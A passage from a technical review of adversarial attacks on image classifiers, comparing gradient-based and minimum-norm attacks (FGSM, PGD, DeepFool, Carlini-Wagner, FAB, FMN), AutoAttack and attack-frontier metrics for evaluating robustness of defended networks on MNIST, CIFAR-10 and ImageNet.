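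Carlini and colleagues agree that the norm-limited attacker does not represent real threats well, but they defend the test as a minimum requirement. An attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible because a classifier that passes the test may still fail in those settings.

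The argument for a small norm is strong for undefended networks. BIM can reduce an undefended classifier to zero accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and changes in how the images look to people can't explain that failure. The argument is weaker at 0.3 on MNIST, where some answers counted as errors are correct because the perturbation has changed the digit.

Making a classifier pass the test can also reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign classifier is worth having if it resists imperceptible changes but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs. A classifier that passes can still be fooled by harmless-looking changes that exceed the norm limit. Sharif and colleagues report that leading defences against norm-limited attacks fail when an attacker slightly rotates or shifts the image.

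## Attacks that optimise each image separately

A test within a norm limit is only as strict as the attack it uses. Standard white-box attacks use the classifier's gradient to compute a new perturbation for each image. A trained generator needs far less computation per image because it outputs its perturbation in one pass. A generator therefore has to match the fooling rates and distances of the per-image attacks.

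*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) shows that many of these attacks solve the same problem. Each one replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, for which the best perturbation has an exact formula. The attacks differ mainly in which loss they approximate, whether they repeat the step, and whether they start from a random point near the image.

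### One gradient step or many

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇J(x, y))

∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and the sign function turns each entry into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, no other L-infinity perturbation of that size raises the loss more. A neural network's gradient changes as the image moves away from x, so the best direction at x may be a poor one at distance ε.

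FGSM is designed to be fast. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a 2015 laptop at 20 milliseconds per image for a small MNIST network and 180 for a CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool took 110 and 1,100 milliseconds, and the original method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 4 seconds and more than 50 seconds. But FGSM needed perturbations about 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's on two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks, measured by L2 norm relative to the image's.

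Part of the gap between FGSM and DeepFool comes from how it was measured, since FGSM used one ε for the whole test set while DeepFool could stop at a different distance for each image. FGSM also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the L-infinity norm better than L2.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

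The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. With a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.5 can reach 0.8 in ten steps, or reverse direction if its gradient changes sign. BIM takes the same steps as PGD but starts at the original image instead of a random point within the budget. Because PGD's starting point is random, an attacker can run it many times on an image and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model.

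The extra steps also help against networks trained on attacked images. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the median perturbation FGSM needed to fool one such network, PGD-AT, was 30% larger than the median BIM needed.

PGD's results depend on the step size and the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried six step sizes between ε/75 and ε on several networks and chose ε/10 for L-infinity and ε/4 for L2. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. Raising this loss makes the true class less probable but does not necessarily cause an error.

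*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) compares two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 30% and the next most likely class 20%, so it still classifies the image correctly. In the second, it gives the true class 35% but another class 57%. The first version has the higher loss (1.196 against 1.057), although only the second fools the network.

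Cross-entropy can also fail for numerical reasons. If a network's scores are very large, the computed probability of the true class rounds to 1, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD cannot update the image. This is a form of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Croce and Hein showed that it explained almost all the apparent robustness of a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had proposed a new training loss as a defence. At 8/255, the network's accuracy under PGD was 90.2%. Dividing all the scores by a million, which changes no prediction, reduced that to 12.9%. With a larger step size, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.5%, and Croce and Hein's own attack reduced it to 0.3% without any rescaling.

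### Searching for the nearest error

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that applies the exact formula for linear classifiers over and over. At the current image it uses the gradients of the class scores as the weights, and picks the class whose boundary then looks closest. Let w be the difference between that class's gradient and the original class's, and gap the difference between their scores. For L2, DeepFool moves the image by

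r = (gap / ‖w‖₂²) w,

and for L-infinity by

r = (gap / ‖w‖₁) sign(w).

DeepFool recomputes the gradients at each new point until the label changes. For two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool can overestimate the minimum distance, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose that after a change of size t, the true class's score exceeds the next highest score by 3 − 2t − t². This margin reaches zero at t = 1, so the minimum distance is 1. At t = 0 the margin is 3 and falls at a rate of 2, so the linear approximation puts the boundary at 1.5. The label has already changed at that point, so DeepFool stops. After its final 2% overshoot it returns 1.53, about 50% more than the minimum.

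The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 makes distance part of what it minimises:

minimise ‖r‖ + c · max(L(x + r), −κ),

where L is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. L is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. With κ = 0, the second term disappears as soon as the label changes, and the rest of the search goes into shrinking r. A larger κ demands a more confident mistake. The method of Szegedy and colleagues has the same two parts, but L measures the lead of the true class directly, so it avoids the problem with cross-entropy in the example by Liu and colleagues.

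The constant c has to suit the image. If c is too small, the optimisation keeps r short but leaves the label unchanged, and if c is too large, r can be longer than necessary. The attacker therefore repeats the whole optimisation with different values of c, chosen by binary search, which makes a careful Carlini-Wagner attack slow. Croce and Hein used 40 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack of Croce and Hein, starts from DeepFool and corrects its tendency to stop too far away. Each iteration works as follows:

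- FAB finds the nearest linearised boundary, as DeepFool does.
- It projects both the current point and the original image onto that boundary, while keeping all values between 0 and 1. DeepFool projects only the current point, ignores the limits and clips the result afterwards.
- It moves to a weighted average of the two projections, with a weight of at most 0.1 on the original image's projection, and overshoots by 5%.
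- If the new point fools the classifier, FAB records it when it is the closest so far, then goes a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues.

After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best result and the original image for a misclassified image even closer to the original. In the one-dimensional example, without the overshoot, FAB also reaches 1.5 first. It then goes back to 1.35, where the lead falls at a rate of 4.7, and the new linear approximation gives 1.03. FAB uses only the ratio of a score gap to its gradient, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect the attack.

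*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which combines PGD's steps with a budget that changes during the search. FMN starts with a budget of zero and uses the linear formula to estimate the distance to the boundary. Once it has found an error, it cuts the budget by a small fraction whenever the current image fools the classifier and raises it whenever the image does not. After each change, it takes one gradient step on L and projects the result into the new budget. The image crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller moves until it settles.

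On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues, the median L-infinity distance was 0.032 for FMN and 0.033 for FAB when settings were chosen separately for each image. The median L2 distances were 0.61 for FMN, 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for Carlini-Wagner. These differences are small, but FMN took 25 milliseconds per query in L-infinity, compared with 85 for FAB, which computes gradients for every class.

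FMN also depended less on its settings than FAB did. When Pintor and colleagues used the same settings for every image, FAB's median perturbation on one robust MNIST network rose from 0.421 to 0.900, while FMN's rose from 0.404 to 0.408. The true median cannot be 0.900, because a flat grey image is never more than 0.5 away from the original.

### Fooling ratios on four undefended networks

Balda and colleagues measured how the share of fooled images rises with the L-infinity budget on two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks, all trained in the ordinary way. The first row shows a small network in which every neuron connects to the whole previous layer. The other three are convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters.

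| Network | Test error | Mean DeepFool distance | Linear estimate | Budget to fool over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Test error is measured on unaltered images. The next two columns give the averages compared earlier. The first is the L-infinity perturbation that DeepFool found, and the second is the estimate from the linear formula, which can be computed without running an attack. The last column gives the perturbation budget DeepFool needs to fool the classifier on more than 99% of the correctly classified images.

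That last budget is between 1.5 and 2.1 times the mean distance. The fooling-ratio curve therefore has a tail beyond the mean, and an attacker with a budget equal to the mean would still fail on some images. Accuracy without an attack does not predict robustness here. The more accurate of the two MNIST networks was harder to fool, but on CIFAR-10 the more accurate network was easier to fool.

The curves compare attacks at equal budgets. Iterative attacks did better than single-step ones, but Balda and colleagues found that the gap was not always significant on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. One step can therefore be nearly as good as many on an undefended network. Their single-step attack, which is FGSM with the score lead L in place of cross-entropy, outperformed FGSM, so the choice of loss matters even for a single step. When they split their attack into several steps with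 equal shares of the budget, it also outperformed DeepFool and PGD.

### The FAB experiment

Croce and Hein ran the most detailed comparison of these attacks. For each dataset they used three networks: one trained normally, one adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, and one against L2 perturbations. They attacked the first 1,000 test images under the L-infinity and L1 norms and the first 500 under L2. For each network and norm they chose five budgets so that accuracy under attack would range from nearly its clean value down towards zero.

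PGD ran with 100 random restarts of 150 steps and FAB with 100 restarts of 100 steps. The step counts differ because a FAB iteration takes three passes through the network and a PGD iteration takes two. Croce and Hein also tuned PGD's step size on several of the networks, which they say gave PGD an advantage. They used the same FAB settings for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and every norm.

PGD works within a fixed budget, so it has no mean distance and does not appear in the next table.

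| Network | L-infinity, DeepFool | L-infinity, FAB | L2, DeepFool | L2, Carlini-Wagner | L2, FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.078 | 0.066 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity | 0.508 | 0.326 | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 | 0.249 | 0.170 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
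| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

An attack can only overestimate the minimum distance, so when two attacks are run on the same images, the one with the smaller mean is stronger and closer to the true value. FAB's L-infinity mean on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is about one and a half grey levels. DeepFool's L-infinity means are 18% to 56% higher than FAB's, with the largest gap on the MNIST network trained against L-infinity. DeepFool's mean there, 0.508, is clearly too high because it exceeds the distance to a flat grey image.

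This reasoning holds only if both attacks succeed on the same images, but Croce and Hein average each attack's distances over only the images where it succeeded. On the same MNIST network, the mean L2 distance was 1.76 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.12 for FAB. These means understate the gap between the attacks, because Carlini-Wagner's mean leaves out many of the images on which it did worst. At an L2 budget of 3.0, it left 46.8% of the images correctly labelled, while FAB left none. Pintor and colleagues count a failure as an infinite distance and use the median, and for this network they report 4.22 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.36 for FAB.

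Much of FAB's lead in L2 also comes from the MNIST network trained against L-infinity. Averaged over all six networks and all budgets, accuracy was 35.6% under FAB, 44.9% under PGD and 45.1% under Carlini-Wagner. Without that network, the averages were 39.6%, 43.0% and 40.9%, which puts Carlini-Wagner close to FAB. Croce and Hein attribute the failures on that network to gradient masking, which affects FAB less because FAB uses the gradient's direction but not its length.

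The L-infinity averages for FAB and PGD were almost equal, at 45.5% and 46.1%. Neither attack was better in every case. Croce and Hein later combined FAB with other attacks in the AutoAttack ensemble.

Stronger attacks take longer to run. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took 31,900 seconds (nearly nine hours) for all five budgets, FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093 seconds, and Carlini-Wagner took 3,691. FAB with 10 restarts took only 1,209 seconds, or 1.2 seconds per image, and average L-infinity accuracy under it was 46.2%, almost the same as under PGD. PGD would be faster if it skipped images it had already fooled at a smaller budget, but Croce and Hein say that FAB with 10 restarts would still be much faster.

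### What adversarial training does to the curve

The same experiment shows how adversarial training, or training on attacked images, changes accuracy at each L-infinity budget.

| Network | Budget | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.05 | 83.4% | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| | 0.07 | 61.5% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| | 0.11 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity | 0.2 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 93.9% |
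| | 0.3 | 93.9% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| | 0.325 | 92.5% | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| | 0.35 | 89.8% | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 1/255 | 62.6% | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| | 2/255 | 37.3% | 22.9% | 21.2% |
| | 3/255 | 19.0% | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | 2/255 | 66.8% | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| | 4/255 | 53.2% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| | 8/255 | 32.9% | 29.6% | 23.3% |
| | 10/255 | 24.5% | 22.4% | 14.4% |

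On MNIST, an adversarially trained network withstands much larger perturbations than an ordinary one. The ordinary network is almost always wrong at 0.11, whereas the trained network stays near 88% accuracy up to 0.3, the budget of its training attacks. Its accuracy then collapses within another 0.05, which a test at 0.3 alone would not show. FAB's mean distance for this network is 0.326, in the middle of that collapse.

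On CIFAR-10 the trained network's accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, without a sudden drop. Training raises FAB's mean distance from 0.006 to 0.024, which is still only about six grey levels, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 89.2% to 79.4%. But the trained network becomes more accurate than the ordinary one before the budget reaches 1/255, where the ordinary network's accuracy is about 56%. The trained network's accuracy is still more than 65% at 2/255.

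How far training against L-infinity attacks protects a network in other norms depends on the dataset. On MNIST, it multiplied the network's mean L-infinity distance by five but raised the mean L2 distance only from 1.00 to 1.12, and the mean L1 distance fell from 6.04 to 3.36. The network became easier to fool with a few large changes, which would be expected if it had learned something like the thresholding trick, since that stops small changes across the image but not large ones. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training increased all three mean distances, including L2 from 0.21 to 0.73 and L1 from 2.87 to 6.03. Training against L2 attacks instead gave a mean L2 distance of 0.70, which was no better.

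The attacks' results differ most at large budgets, where few images are left to fool. On the trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD and FAB are almost level at 4/255, but at 10/255 accuracy is 22.4% under PGD and 14.4% under FAB. The gap is wider in L2, where raising the budget from 1.0 to 1.25 lowers accuracy only from 33.8% to 33.2% under PGD, but from 21.4% to 11.2% under FAB. By the rule of Carlini and colleagues, an accuracy curve that levels off above zero points to a fault in the attack, and FAB's results confirm that PGD has one here.

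FAB was weaker than PGD on the trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.325, where it left 81.3% accuracy and PGD left 64.7%. FAB's curve alone would therefore overstate the perturbation size at which accuracy collapses.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Later attacks have only slightly lowered the reported accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues list a claimed accuracy of 44.7% at 8/255 and 44.0% under the best evaluation available in 2021. They took the network from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. One of the ranking's top five entries at the time, which was trained with additional unlabelled images, had a claimed accuracy of 62.5%, which fell to 59.5%. These drops are small compared with the fall from 90.2% to 0.3% in the gradient-masking example.

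Some adversarially trained networks keep less than 44% accuracy. The network that Croce and Hein trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 23.3% at 8/255 under FAB. Without an attack, its accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 87.3% for PGD-AT.

Liu and colleagues more recently tested five defences on one architecture, WideResNet-28-10. Their attack, SDM, takes signed gradient steps within a budget, as PGD does, but changes the loss between stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class. Later stages lower the probability of the second most probable class, then the third, and so on, to raise the most probable wrong class above the true one. The table shows accuracy under attack, calculated from their error rates, for four defences that each modify ordinary adversarial training.

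| Defence | No attack | PGD | SDM | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.1% | 50.9% | 46.7% | 47.0% | 46.2% |
| MART | 81.1% | 54.1% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| HAT | 86.7% | 53.5% | 52.1% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| LOAT | 84.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 51.6% | 50.7% |

The accuracy of the fifth defence, adversarial training in the style of Madry and colleagues, fell from 90.3% to 44.4% under AutoAttack and to 43.7% when Liu and colleagues added SDM. Both results are close to the 44.0% for the original network, so eight years of better attacks seem to have barely changed the estimate for this kind of training.

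The choice of attack matters more when comparing defences. Under PGD, MART appears slightly more robust than HAT, but under AutoAttack it is five points worse. PGD overestimated MART's accuracy by more than six points and HAT's by less than one. This happened even with 1,000 PGD steps, which suggests that the problem is the loss function.

However, no loss was best in every norm. Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's loss within a fixed budget. Against TRADES, it produced a higher error rate than PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255 (52.6% versus 49.2%) but a lower one at an L2 budget of 1.0 (52.3% versus 59.6%).

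SDM's advantage over AutoAttack is modest. Adding it to the ensemble lowered accuracy at 8/255 by between about half a point and just over one point, and the only evidence comes from SDM's designers. The five defences also fall short of the best accuracy reached on CIFAR-10, since none matches the 59.5% that Pintor and colleagues listed in 2021. Liu and colleagues also used SDM instead of PGD to generate the training attacks, which lowered error rates under attack by an average of 2.2 points.

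## Measuring the whole curve with many attacks

No per-image attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image and every network, so researchers run several attacks and keep the best result for each image. AutoAttack, the standard combination, does this at one perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine attacks to estimate the whole robustness-perturbation curve. Shirian and colleagues hold the L1 budget fixed and limit how far any single value may move, which changes the shape of the perturbation.

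### AutoAttack and its single budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning anything. It runs four attacks within a given budget and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
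- Auto-PGD with a loss called DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- Square Attack, a black-box attack, with 5,000 queries per image

The first three take 100 steps per run. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks whether to reduce it after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. The attack therefore explores the permitted range with long steps before refining the result with shorter ones.

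DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, where logits are the network's raw class scores. For a true class y it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so very large scores cannot flatten this loss as they flatten cross-entropy.

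Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks defended against L-infinity attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.8% under the most reliable version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced average accuracy to 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy much more than the automatic step size did.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy fell below the papers' reported figures in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 classifiers. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

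AutoAttack tests a fixed perturbation budget, so plotting a curve requires a separate run at each budget. RobustBench uses it at only one budget per norm, which for CIFAR-10 is the usual 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2.

### The attack frontier and the optimality index

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to score an attack over the whole curve. They ran 102 implementations of about twenty attacks and allowed each 2,000 queries per image. A query is one pass through the network, either forward to get the scores or backward to get the gradient. They turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm attacks by searching for the smallest budget that worked.

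The attack frontier takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image:

d*(x) = the minimum of d_a(x) over all attacks a in the pool.

The distances for different images may come from different attacks. Sorting these distances gives the frontier's robustness-perturbation curve, which is at or below the curve of every attack in the pool.

Let ρ_a(ε) be the accuracy that attack a leaves at budget ε, and let ε_min be the smallest budget at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. The area under the attack's curve is

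A_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min.

A stronger attack has a smaller area. The Attack Optimality Index compares it with the area A* under the frontier:

AOI_a = (ρ(0) ε_min − A_a) / (ρ(0) ε_min − A*).

Here ρ(0) is accuracy without an attack, and ρ(0) ε_min is the area under the accuracy curve for an attack that never fools the network within ε_min. The index is 0 for such an attack and 1 for an attack that matches the frontier on every image. Cinà and colleagues call this index local optimality.

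Suppose a network classifies four of five images correctly, and two attacks find these distances for the four:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The frontier reaches zero accuracy at 0.07, so ε_min is 0.07 and the largest possible area is 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056. Each image adds one fifth of its distance to the area, and distances above 0.07 count as 0.07. The areas are 0.038 for A, 0.040 for B and 0.036 for the frontier. The index is therefore (0.056 − 0.038)/(0.056 − 0.036) = 0.90 for A, and 0.80 for B.

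B would be the better attack by mean distance, at 0.0525 against 0.055 for A. The index ranks A higher because it does not count how far A goes beyond 0.07 on the fourth image. The choice of measure can change the ranking when two attacks are close.

The hardest image also strongly affects the index, because it sets ε_min. If both attacks had needed 0.27 for the fourth image, A would score 0.99 and B 0.96, even with the first three images unchanged. An attack can therefore have an index of 99% despite sizeable errors on easy images.

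On five CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity, Auto-PGD had an average index of 97.5%, BIM 94.6%, FGSM 62.9%, and one version of DeepFool 46.8%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which is the argument for combining them.

The software also affected the scores. Under L1, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while another library's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting that made the second version start five runs at each budget instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying the smaller budgets. A researcher who compared a new attack with that version would see a large improvement that came mostly from the setting.

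### An upper bound that depends on the pool

The frontier distance, like the distance from a single attack, is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because every attack in the pool may have missed a closer misclassified image.

Adding an attack to the pool can lower the frontier but never raise it, and lowering it changes the scores of the attacks already there. If a third attack fooled the network on image 1 at 0.01, A's index would fall from 0.90 to 0.82 and B's from 0.80 to 0.73, even though neither attack would be any weaker.

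An index of 1 therefore means that an attack is as good as the pool, which may itself be poor. If a network masks its gradient, every gradient-based attack may stop far from the decision boundary. All of them could then score close to 1 against a frontier that greatly overstates the network's robustness.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure the gradient or include steps with no gradient, because it contains only white-box attacks that follow the gradient. AutoAttack partly avoids this limit because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

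Neither their pool nor AttackBench's includes a generator-based attack. Adding one would be simple in principle, because the frontier requires only a distance for each image. Accounting for its queries would be harder, because a generator makes most of them during training and then needs only one pass per image. A limit on queries per image would not count the training queries.

Neither evaluation covers MNIST either. Both use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so they offer no newer check on the MNIST curves from the FAB experiment.

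### Ensembles for the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. They used 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm. They chose the combinations of attacks using 17 of the networks and held out the other 13, including eight CIFAR-10 networks, for testing.

The pool contained seven minimum-norm algorithms, including FMN and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget during the search as FMN does. Each algorithm ran for up to 1,000 queries per image. The researchers repeated the runs with each of the nine most likely wrong classes as the target and, for most algorithms, from five random starting points. They recorded the best distance every ten queries.

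Running the whole pool on every new defence would take a lot of computation, so they looked for smaller ensembles that come close to the frontier. They start with no attacks and calculate how much the average index over the 17 networks would rise if each possible run were given more queries, in amounts of 100. They then pick the option with the largest rise per extra query and repeat until the query budget is used up. This calculation needs only the distances already recorded.

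The procedure produces three nested ensembles for each norm, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The smallest L-infinity ensemble uses 800 queries for FMN, 800 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 2,400 for Auto-PGD with DLR. Average indices on the held-out networks stayed within 0.4 points of those on the 17 networks used for selection, so the procedure did not simply fit those 17.

### Results against AutoAttack

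To get the curve needed for AutoAttack's index, Scionis and colleagues ran the attack at ten budgets for each network and drew straight lines between the results. The next table gives averages for the 13 held-out networks, with AutoAttack's averages calculated from the individual scores. The last two columns count the networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, first by index and then by accuracy at the usual budget.

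| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Matched or beaten, whole curve | Matched or beaten, one budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack is most convincing in L2. Even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 networks. At the usual L2 budgets, the largest ensemble lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. Most of that difference came from ImageNet, where it averaged 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 on the eight CIFAR-10 networks.

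In L-infinity the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the two methods never differed by more than half a point on a held-out network, and AutoAttack was usually level or slightly ahead. The new ensembles therefore offer no advantage for measuring accuracy at 8/255 alone.

Two details of the comparison favour the ensembles. Where AutoAttack's real curve dips below the straight lines between its ten points, its area comes out too large and its index too low. The frontier also comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, which excludes FAB and Square Attack, so it would miss any close error that only FAB or Square Attack found. These effects could explain some of the 0.3-point gap in L-infinity, but they are less likely to explain the 2.4-point gap in L2.

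The computation needed for AutoAttack and for an ensemble is hard to compare. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has fooled the network, so the computation it needs depends on the defence. With L-infinity perturbations, it used an average of 192 queries per image on a network that it reduced to 0% accuracy, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8%. However, each AutoAttack run covers only one perturbation size, while an ensemble measures the whole curve with an amount of computation fixed in advance.

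There was no AutoAttack baseline for L0. The 12,000-query ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out networks, which shows only that it came close to the best distances in its own pool.

The nested ensembles also allow a first check of a new defence with fewer queries. More queries can only lower a defence's curve, so if the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new defence. In their example, one CIFAR-10 network's L-infinity curve was below another's at every budget. But the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, so a stronger attack could still reverse the order.

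### Rankings that change with the budget

The curves for two of the CIFAR-10 defences, C19 and C9, cross under L2 attacks. C19 was trained on L-infinity attacks, and C9 on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. At the customary L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack left C19 with 71.1% accuracy and C9 with 58.9%, but C9 was more accurate at larger budgets. A ranking at 0.5 would put C19 far ahead, although the areas under the two curves are nearly equal.

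Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets to see how common such changes are. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five ranks across those budgets.

The rank changes are less dramatic than they sound, because many of the defences have similar accuracy. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the networks in eighth and thirteenth place were only 3.1 points apart. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of the changes could be due to chance. Some are also expected at small budgets, where the order depends mostly on accuracy without an attack. The reversal of a 12-point lead between C19 and C9 is stronger evidence than the number of rank changes.

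Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that does not require a chosen budget. For each image they take the largest distance that any of the networks achieved, and they call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A network's Defence Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under that frontier. These are the scores of five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
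|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
| C8 | L1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% |
| C11 | L2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| C16 | L0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% |

C6, C8, C11 and C16 each rank first of the 20 in the norm they trained against. C6 ranks in the bottom half in the other three norms, and C16 does even worse. C9, which trained against three norms, has the most even scores of the five but ranks only fifteenth in L-infinity. The choice of norm therefore affects the ranking even more than the choice of budget does.

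Instead of relying on one chosen budget, the index gives every budget the same weight, which is also a choice. It covers budgets up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero, so it may include perturbations large enough to change the correct label. The index can also disagree with the usual test. C6 ranks first over the whole L-infinity curve, but at 8/255 it was about a percentage point less accurate than two other networks. Scionis and colleagues advise anyone choosing between two defences to consider which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

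### The same L1 budget, concentrated or spread out

A curve for one norm doesn't show what the perturbations look like. An L1 budget of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image lets an attack change four values from black to full brightness, or all 3,072 values by 0.0013, about a third of a grey level. Shirian and colleagues asked how much of the success of L1 attacks depends on large changes to a few values.

They added a cap c on the change to any one value, so a perturbation r had to meet three conditions:

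‖r‖₁ ≤ B, ‖r‖∞ ≤ c, and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

With c = 1, the cap has no effect because no value can change by more than 1. With B = 4 and c = 16/255, an attacker must change at least 64 values to use the whole budget.

After every step, the attacks moved to the nearest perturbation that met these conditions. Finding it means subtracting the same amount λ from the size of every change, setting changes smaller than λ to zero, and reducing any still above the cap to the cap. If capping alone brings the total within B, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the total equal B.

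Suppose an attack would brighten three black pixels by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 without the limits B = 0.6 and c = 0.4. Taking λ = 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the cap reduces the first to 0.4, so the changes use the whole budget. Without the cap, λ would be 0.4 and the result 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Clipping that result afterwards gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which leaves a sixth of the budget unused.

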